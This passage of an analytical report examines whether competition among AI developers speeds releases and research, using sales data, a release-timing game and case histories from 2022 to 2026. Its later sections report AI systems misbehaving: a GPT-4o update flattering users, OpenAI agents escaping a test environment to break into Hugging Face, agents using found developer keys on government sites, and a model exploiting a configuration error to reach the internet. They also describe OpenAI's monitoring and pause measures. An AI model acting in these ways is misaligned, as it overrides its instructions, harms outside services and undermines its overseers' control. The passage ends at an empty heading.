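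In the formula, a developer that halts releases regains its old share when it returns with a frontier model. Buyers take time to switch, with about half of the adjustment happening in the first five and a half weeks. This delay slows the recovery, but it also slows the loss of customers at the start of a halt. The formula leaves out anything that would make the loss last, such as customers rebuilding their products around a rival's model or investors losing confidence.

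If every developer of closed models stopped improving what it sold, each would still lose share to the alternatives, but much more slowly than if it stopped alone. The loss would be 0.53 log points a year, so after six months each would keep 77 percent of its share instead of 36. This is a commercial reason for developers to agree on a slower pace, and it fits the AI employees' argument that no company can risk slowing down alone. The advantage of stopping together shrinks as open-weight models catch up. The gap between them and the frontier roughly halved during the period, which would double the rate of loss under a common halt and leave each developer with 58 percent of its share after six months.

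Developers also need to recover the cost of each model. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026) that a developer earns back much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay uses up part of that time. Zhang and colleagues' figures support the first part of this argument. They estimate that a version's lifetime revenue is typically about five months' worth of what it earns just after launch. But they also note that one version doesn't have to pay for itself, since its developer reuses data, methods and often a pretrained base in the next. After a release that puts a developer ahead, its lead in capability shrinks by about 60 percent in a year, while its share of revenue shows no measurable decline. The revenue estimate is imprecise, and these developers kept releasing new versions, so the estimate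 doesn't show that a developer could keep its revenue without new versions.

### Why developers take turns

Zhang and colleagues also built a game in which two equal developers choose when to release. The research frontier advances at a fixed rate. Each month, a developer can pay a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier, or wait while its current model falls further behind.

The most important feature of the game is that a developer gains more by being ahead than it loses by being behind. A developer with 27 percent of the market and evenly matched rivals rises to 46 percent if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, and drops to 14 percent if it falls 0.3 behind. If it spends half its time in each position, it averages 30 percent, which is better than staying level at 27. Each developer therefore prefers to let its rival release first and then overtake it, and the two never release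 in the same month.

How often the two developers release depends on what a release costs. The table also gives the release frequency that would maximise their joint profit, and the average improvement per release (the yearly advance of the frontier divided by the number of releases a year).

| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases per developer per year when competing | Releases that maximise joint profit | Improvement per release when competing (standard deviations) |
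|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.8% | 4 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

At the lower release costs, developers in the game release four to six times a year, as the leading companies do in the sales data. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the game's result depends on the cost of a release, which Zhang and colleagues put anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of annual revenue. At 4 percent, developers release once or twice a year, and between 1 and 3 percent the game has no stable release pattern.

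The comparison with joint profit isolates the effect of competition, so it is more useful for assessing the objection. Competing developers release a third to a half more often than they would to maximize joint profit when releases are cheap, and only slightly more often when releases are expensive. On these numbers, competition shortens the release interval, but does not make it several times shorter.

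In this game, the frontier advances at the same rate whatever the developers do, so the extra releases don't bring dangerous models any closer, though they could leave less time to test each version. The study's general account of release costs includes evaluation and safety work, so a rule that made this work more expensive would probably lead to fewer releases. If the cost of a release rose from 0.8 to 4 percent, each developer would go from four releases a year to one or two, and the average jump in capability would more than double.

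### What release dates can tell

Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks up to May 2026. It released eight of the 30 frontier versions in that period, at a median of one week after a rival's frontier release.

The other 22 frontier versions came out about once every five weeks. If their timing had been random, an unrelated release would typically have come three or four weeks after the latest one. The actual gap of one week is some evidence that the company was reacting to its rivals, but eight releases are too few to settle it. Releases may also bunch together because several companies received the same generation of chips or wanted to launch before the same conference. And a developer can't train and test a frontier model in a week. At most it can bring forward one that is nearly ready, which may reduce the final testing but is little evidence about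 the speed of the research behind it. The game doesn't explain the timing either, since it predicts a gap of one or two months at these frequencies.

Releases have become much more frequent across the industry. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted a new frontier model from the major developers every 38 days in 2023, every 29 days in 2024, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days in the first part of 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, estimates that a frontier model now keeps the top position for about 41 days.

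The number of models released across the industry can rise without any company speeding up. Five developers that each release every ten weeks together average a new model every two weeks, and a sixth would shorten that interval. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) therefore looked at five laboratories separately in June, and found that two were releasing faster over time while three were not. It tested a suggestion by the business professor Ethan Mollick that companies whose AI helps build the next model should release at shorter and shorter intervals. If Mollick is right, some of the acceleration comes from faster development inside those companies, which would have sped up even if customers never switched to a competitor. Competition for customers would affect all five laboratories, so it is hard to explain by competition alone why only two sped up.

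### Customers who stay

OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and neither do the developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Even on OpenRouter, the loss of share varies a great deal with what customers use the model for:

| Use | Part of classified usage | Time for a frontier version's share to halve |
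|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |

Programming accounts for most of the overall result. A coding agent that makes fewer mistakes is worth a lot to its users, and they change models quickly. In translation, older models are apparently good enough, so a developer that earned its money mainly from translation would have little commercial reason to hurry. The formula predicts most of these differences reasonably well, since buyers in programming are the most sensitive to capability, but it wrongly predicts a decline in translation.

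Demirer and colleagues studied records of how businesses used AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service from July 2023 to June 2025. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one model, and most of the others gave more than 90 percent of their work to a single model. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the most popular older models fell steeply and immediately. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so firms could move to a new version without changing developer. A company may therefore need frequent releases more to keep such customers on its latest model than to stop them from leaving for another developer.

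Payment records also suggest that customers add developers more readily than they drop them. Ramp, which handles companies' payments, reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* (February 2026) that about 4 percent of the businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic cancelled each month, and that about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. At 4 percent a month, a developer would lose 22 percent of its customers in six months, compared with 64 percent of its share in the illustration above. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a business can keep a subscription while giving most of its new work to a rival. Both companies were also releasing new models at the time, so cancellations might well be more common during a halt.

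Companies' choice of AI vendor can still change a good deal within a year. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that by April 2026, 34.4 percent of the American businesses in its data were paying Anthropic and 32.3 percent were paying OpenAI. Anthropic's figure had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed. Ramp's figures from May are stronger evidence that many customers aren't loyal to one vendor, because 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another (*The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner*, 2026).

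The largest companies expected slower change. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports on a survey by the investment firm a16z in which OpenAI received about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. The companies' technology chiefs expected that share to fall only to 53 percent in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. But 81 percent of the companies were already using or testing three or more families of models, up from 68 percent a year earlier, so many could move work between developers. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year provide 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the research firm Sacra.

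Many customers don't want the newest model, even from a developer they already use. A month after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it accounted for only 6 percent of Anthropic usage and 11 percent of Anthropic spending in Ramp's data, according to the investor Tunguz. Fable 5 was expensive, and customers used cheaper models for most of their work. Together, these figures suggest that a short delay would cost a developer much less among established businesses than on OpenRouter. A long delay could cost it a large part of those businesses' new spending.

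### From faster releases to faster research

A developer under pressure can release an existing model sooner or try to develop better models sooner. Sales data are mostly evidence about earlier releases, because they show when a version went on sale and how much people used it, but not when the research began or how much the developer spent on it.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, buyers reward capability strongly, so a developer has good reason to improve its models. But a stronger rival reduces the profit from any given improvement when the developer's own share is below 68 percent, as it was for every version in the data. In a variant where developers choose how much to invest in capability, one that is 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one that is 0.3 ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier. A rival's release might therefore discourage a developer that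 has fallen behind rather than speed it up. These predictions come from estimated demand, and nobody has checked them against research budgets.

According to the study, the race produces too little investment. When a developer improves its model, some of its extra profit comes at the expense of rivals, which encourages it to invest too much. But buyers also gain more from the improvement than they pay for it, and the developer ignores that benefit when it decides how much to invest. Under the study's main assumptions, the profit taken from rivals is 74 percent as large as buyers' gain beyond what they pay, so an improvement is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer that makes it.

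That calculation includes profits and buyers' benefits but leaves out catastrophic risk, which leads to the opposite conclusion in Gan's race model. If the expected harm to other people from each improvement exceeded just 17 percent of the developer's gain from it, the same sales data would imply that developers were investing too much.

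## How rivals responded to particular releases, 2022 to 2025

Release dates alone can't show why a developer launched a model when it did. For a few launches, memos, interviews and company documents can help show whether competition only moved the launch date or also sped up research.

### Claude, which Anthropic kept to itself

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. The company also avoided publishing most of its capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

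OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. If Anthropic had released Claude that spring or summer, the chatbot boom might have begun up to half a year earlier, though a little-known startup might also have attracted much less attention. Anthropic's wait therefore delayed the boom by a few months at most.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude could hardly have persuaded competitors to slow down too, since Anthropic didn't explain it publicly until March 2023, when the delay was already ending. Some critics suspect that OpenAI's staff had heard about Claude, or seen it demonstrated, and that this helped to prompt ChatGPT. Nobody has shown this, but if it's true, a developer can set off a race with a model it hasn't released.

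After a short period behind the frontier, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of having earlier given investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and says the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

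### ChatGPT and Google's code red

Roose (2023) reports in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that in mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives unexpectedly told staff to release a chatbot quickly. In Willison's summary of Roose's reporting, OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent two weeks working towards the launch. Much of the system already existed, and OpenAI's customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, so fear of competition brought forward the launch of a nearly finished product.

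Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" in December 2022, and managers reassigned teams to develop and release AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. A January 2023 New York Times story, carried by the Deccan Herald, described slides with plans for more than 20 new products and a search engine with chatbot features that year.

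According to the slides, Google still gave priority to factual accuracy and safety in the search chatbot, but it set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate speech rather than prevent them. Through a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", Google pushed the employees who reviewed products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were launching products before anyone fully understood them.

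Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it ran on LaMDA, a language model Google had announced in 2021 and already offered to a small number of people. Bard opened to the public in March. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as later saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because it still had a lot of issues. Pichai has an interest in suggesting that Google wasn't far behind, but LaMDA's existence supports the claim.

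Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot on February 7, a day after Google's announcement. Microsoft had started the project before ChatGPT's release, though the chatbot is often cited as another product of the rush. Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, wrote that month that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous summer. ChatGPT may have brought the launch forward.

Both chatbots had embarrassing faults. Google's promotional material for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Critics can cite this as a case of companies releasing products before they were ready. Defenders of incremental release can answer that users found the faults while they were still fairly harmless and that Microsoft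 responded quickly.

What Google did next is better evidence of faster research. In April 2023, it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and the combined laboratory built Gemini. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress. Google might have merged them eventually without ChatGPT, but the timing and the code red suggest competition played a part.

The Washington Post story *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reported that Google had also restricted what its researchers could publish, and had tightened the rules for those working on language models after the code red. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had published it for anyone to use. This part of Google's response to ChatGPT may have slowed AI development elsewhere by keeping later discoveries from competitors.

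### GPT-4 and the forecasts of acceleration

OpenAI launched GPT-4, its next major model after GPT-3.5, on March 14, 2023. It had already trained the model by August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's success can't have paid for the training.

In the safety section of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that a race lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and makes powerful AI arrive sooner. OpenAI says this risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch. It also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the launch, including its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing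 GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI launched without the extra delay and didn't explain why. It called the method experimental and didn't publish the indicators or the size of the predicted effects. Skilled forecasters expected the release date to matter, and OpenAI knew this when it went ahead, but the exercise can't show whether the forecasters were right.

A six-month delay to GPT-4 would also have been hard to carry out. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft revealed that Bing's chatbot had already been running on it for five weeks. To keep GPT-4 from the public until September, OpenAI would have had to persuade Microsoft, its largest investor, to withdraw a product it had just launched.

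OpenAI had learned from recent launches that announcing a product quietly does little to limit rivals' reactions when the product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. It presumably had ChatGPT in mind, which it had introduced as a low-key "research preview". Rivals reacted because millions of people used ChatGPT, and a developer can't hide that.

OpenAI expected GPT-4 to have most of its effect abroad by increasing demand for competing products there. Some of that competition began before GPT-4 came out, as the Chinese company Baidu was already preparing a chatbot for March 2023.

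### Decoding Intentions and the dispute at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, contrasts Anthropic's delay with OpenAI's launches. It examines how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to keep its word. One form is a commitment with "installment costs", which the sender bears over time.

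Helen Toner, a co-author of the report, was also on OpenAI's board. The report treats Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a commitment with installment costs, because the company gave up possible future revenue. It says that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4 was a less successful signal because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes a passage in which Toner and her co-authors praise Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur".

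Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, but in November the board dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost the board seat.

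The dispute shows how sensitive OpenAI was to the charge that it had started a race, but not whether the charge was true. The Decoder reported that the board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, after members concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but not manipulative.

*Decoding Intentions* also provides limited evidence about the speed of AI development. Giving up revenue can show that a company is sincere, but there is no sign that any competitor slowed down because Anthropic gave it up.

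### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a model of this type, o1-preview, four months earlier. The success of o1-preview probably encouraged DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was already working in this direction. In February 2024 it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used to train R1.

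Altman wrote on X on January 27 that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to DeepSeek. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January, so there is no sign that it moved the launch forward. In early February, OpenAI also began to show users more of its models' reasoning, as DeepSeek already did, but this product change did not require faster research.

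Investors' first reaction was the opposite of what the objection predicts. R1 seemed to show that developers could build good models with fewer chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. The large technology companies still spent heavily on data centers that year.

R1 probably sped up research at companies and universities that had been trying to work out how o1 reasoned. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. OpenAI already knew how to do this, so R1 helped frontier developers less than those further behind. Those further behind would have learned much less if DeepSeek had sold access to R1 without publishing the method.

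### Training on a rival's answers

Even without a released model's parameters or method, competitors can learn from it through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like those that remain. DeepSeek did this openly, improving six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with R1.

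Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful to rivals. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A developer can also block accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but it has to show customers the answers it sells.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors.

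Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones partly by distilling American models on a large scale and partly through loopholes in US export controls. Anthropic also says that a shortage of compute holds them back. It is unclear how much distillation has helped them.

Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories both have an interest in how much the outputs of American models helped Chinese ones. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and they want credit for their own research. Measuring the effect would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs, and no public experiment has done this at the frontier.

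Distillation depends on release, because competitors need to see a model's answers to copy them. It mostly helps developers who are behind, since a model that imitates another's answers doesn't easily surpass it. Distillation may therefore do little to bring forward the first dangerous model. But it does put more developers close behind the leader, and the response to a safety problem isn't complete until each of them has adopted the correction. A shorter lead also gives the leader less time to earn money from a model, and so more reason to hurry the next one.

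### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it did better than OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. On December 1, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in a memo. Goldman reported that Altman was putting more resources into ChatGPT and delaying other projects, including OpenAI's advertising plans. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 and less than a month after its previous model, GPT-5.1.

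The evidence conflicts on whether competition led OpenAI to launch GPT-5.2 early. The Independent's *OpenAI rushes out new AI model after 'code red' declared* (2025) cites reports in The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch forward because of competition. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had planned to launch later in December, then chose December 9. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the code red was the reason for launching that week, though she said it had helped with the release. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had been building GPT-5.2 for many months and that some customers had been testing it for several weeks.

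If The Verge's sources were right, competition brought the launch forward by less than three weeks. It can't have sped up the model's development much, because the customers had apparently begun testing it before Altman declared the code red. This is the clearest case of an earlier release without faster research. The lost time could still matter for safety if OpenAI would have used it for testing.

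The code red may have sped up later work. The Standard reported that OpenAI paused projects outside its core business and redirected teams to accelerate development. Simo described this as an increase in resources for ChatGPT in general, which could mean anything from a better interface to a more capable model. OpenAI also delayed a new source of revenue by postponing advertising, so in this case competition slightly weakened revenue as a cause of faster development. The code red seems to have been short. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, Gemini 3 did less damage than Altman had feared, and OpenAI was looking to end the code red in January.

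### How much sooner because of ChatGPT?

ChatGPT probably had the largest effect of any release in this period, but people disagree about how large it was. Some believe it brought forward years of investment. Others think it changed little, because several companies had the technology and a similar product was months away.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. Critics therefore blamed this kind of safety research for making AI more profitable. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued that it had sped up AI development less than critics claimed. He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway and that other methods worked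 nearly as well. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Paul Christiano in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had such an impact because people hadn't realised how good language models had become, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

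Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Including other effects, Christiano guessed that AGI would come one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would be aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, and partly because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal.

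The result depends on how much companies were already spending. Another commenter thought the major technology companies would spend closer to $50 billion on AI in 2023, which would make an extra $10 billion a 20 percent increase. If the effect is proportional, Christiano's own conversion would make a lasting increase of that size worth eight to ten weeks, which is within Habryka's range.

ChatGPT came out 10 weeks before Bing's chatbot and 15 weeks before GPT-4. If either of those later releases would have started the same rush, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by roughly 10 to 15 weeks, and later progress by at most the same amount. Habryka's estimate is close to this upper limit, while Christiano assumes that most later progress would have come at about the same time anyway.

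Companies can have a technology for a long time without releasing it. Google had announced LaMDA a year and a half before ChatGPT and was still holding it back, as Anthropic was with Claude. Microsoft and OpenAI seem unlikely to have been as cautious, because OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for launch since August 2022 and Microsoft was eager to take search business from Google. If they had been, the rush might have started much later. ChatGPT may have hurried both companies, though, in which case it brought the rush forward by more than 15 weeks.

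Habryka later cited Bing's chatbot as evidence that RLHF had mattered. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and Habryka considered the result commercially unviable. If that guess is right, a successful chatbot needed more than a good language model and a willingness to launch, and fewer companies were close to having one.

Losing even 16 weeks would use up nearly all of the margin in the earlier example, where the correction is ready four months before the dangerous model. Christiano, however, doubted that slower progress in 2023 would have helped much, because he expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had models much closer to being dangerous. He also thought holding spending down early would lead to faster growth later, which would cancel most of the delay.

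These estimates cover a single release and assume that GPT-4 still came out within months. If every developer had kept its chatbots private for years, no similar product would have replaced ChatGPT, and the delay could have been much longer.

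## What developers did after warnings in 2025 and 2026

The last step in the objection is that developers release the next model before they have fixed the problems the last one revealed. Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have received several clear warnings about their own models. Both have published enough for outsiders to compare how long they took to respond with how soon they released another model.

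| Warning | Date | Response | Time taken | Company's next frontier release | A later release by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update flatters users | April 2025 | OpenAI restores the previous version | 4 days | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, May 22, 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at hacking | April 2026 | Anthropic limits access, then releases a similar model with safeguards | About 2 months | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, July 9, 2026 |
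| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and tightens controls | 2 weeks for some training, until August 28 for the largest run | GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder, October 12, 2026 |
| Tests can't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra | August 7, 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and delays its release | At most 5 weeks | GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder, October 12, 2026 |
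| OpenAI agents exceed their instructions on government websites | September 25, 2026 (disclosed) | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | About 4 weeks at most | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November 2026 | Meta's Muse Wonder, October 12, 2026 |
| None, by Anthropic's account | November 2026 | Anthropic delays training of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Too early to say | Too early to say |

The last column names one major release by a rival, which may not have been the first. It does little to show whether rivals took advantage of a delay, because they release so often that one of them will almost always launch something during a month-long pause.

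### A fault that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter people. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the older rewards that had limited flattery.

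The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results and user feedback. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on April 27, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about a day later. The correction was quick because the old version was ready to use and no research had to wait. OpenAI also promised that doubts about a model's behaviour could block future launches even when its metrics looked good.

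This is the best-documented case of a developer shipping despite a warning, because OpenAI admits it did so. But OpenAI points to users' approval as the reason and doesn't mention any rival's release.

A lasting correction was harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In October, according to a November 2025 New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "code orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goal was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. So withdrawing a bad update did OpenAI almost no harm, but making its chatbot less ingratiating may have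 driven users away while competitors were trying to attract them.

### Two months with Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

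Here Anthropic held back a strong product, Mythos, until it had a correction it considered good enough. The wait doesn't seem to have hurt the company much, as its revenue more than doubled that quarter. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but Anthropic was short of chips and would have had to take some from customers of its other models.

A limited release doesn't by itself slow research, because the developer has already trained the model and can keep using it. Anthropic's decision probably did little to lengthen the time to danger, but it gave defenders a head start, which shortens the response time. By early August, OpenAI was also worried about the hacking ability of one of its models, so organisations had about four months between Anthropic's announcement and the next such warning from a major developer.

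### What OpenAI stopped after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI described its response the following month in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed this work piece by piece and restarted what met stricter rules. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer.

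A second warning came on August 7, while some of this work was still on hold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that lacked the stricter controls. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

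OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was indeed critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The model was on sale by September 11 (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). The launch came at most five weeks after the first announcement.

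OpenAI had previously monitored only the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model before Astra. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute of the work it covers, and says that the new security standards as a whole caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

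OpenAI's own tests suggest that the work on Astra helped. In one test modelled on the July incident, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding systems as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, researchers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. But OpenAI designed these tests and judged the results, and a model that avoids a trap resembling the July incident could still fail in a new setting.

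The pauses hardly show up in OpenAI's release dates. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 and Astra in the first third of September, eight or nine weeks later. Leading developers typically release four to six times a year, or once every nine to thirteen weeks, so the interval was short by the industry's standards even though it included a major incident, a two-week halt and a delayed launch. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release had been pushed back by some weeks, so the interval would have been even shorter without the pauses. Astra was evidently far along when the break-in happened, and the pause on larger runs mainly affected its successors.

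### The second OpenAI pause

OpenAI paused training again on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after the company said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had been searching federal websites and had gone beyond what they were asked to do. In one case they found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, all of which turned out to be public. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

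Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a different cause, a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The article appeared on October 24, so the pause lasted about four weeks at most. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about ten weeks after the first Astra.

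If Reuters is right about the trigger, OpenAI had underestimated the response time in August. It restarted its largest run on August 28 because its new requirements were in place, and within about a month another model had found a way onto the internet. To its credit, the company stopped again, even though its new product was very popular and competitors were still training.

Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Its internal controls were weaker, so the break-in wasn't a case of a developer rushing an unsafe model to customers.

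Competitors did not match the August pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Every major developer had reported security incidents by then, so Anthropic was asking the public to trust its judgement that its own incidents were less serious. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

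### Anthropic's six weeks

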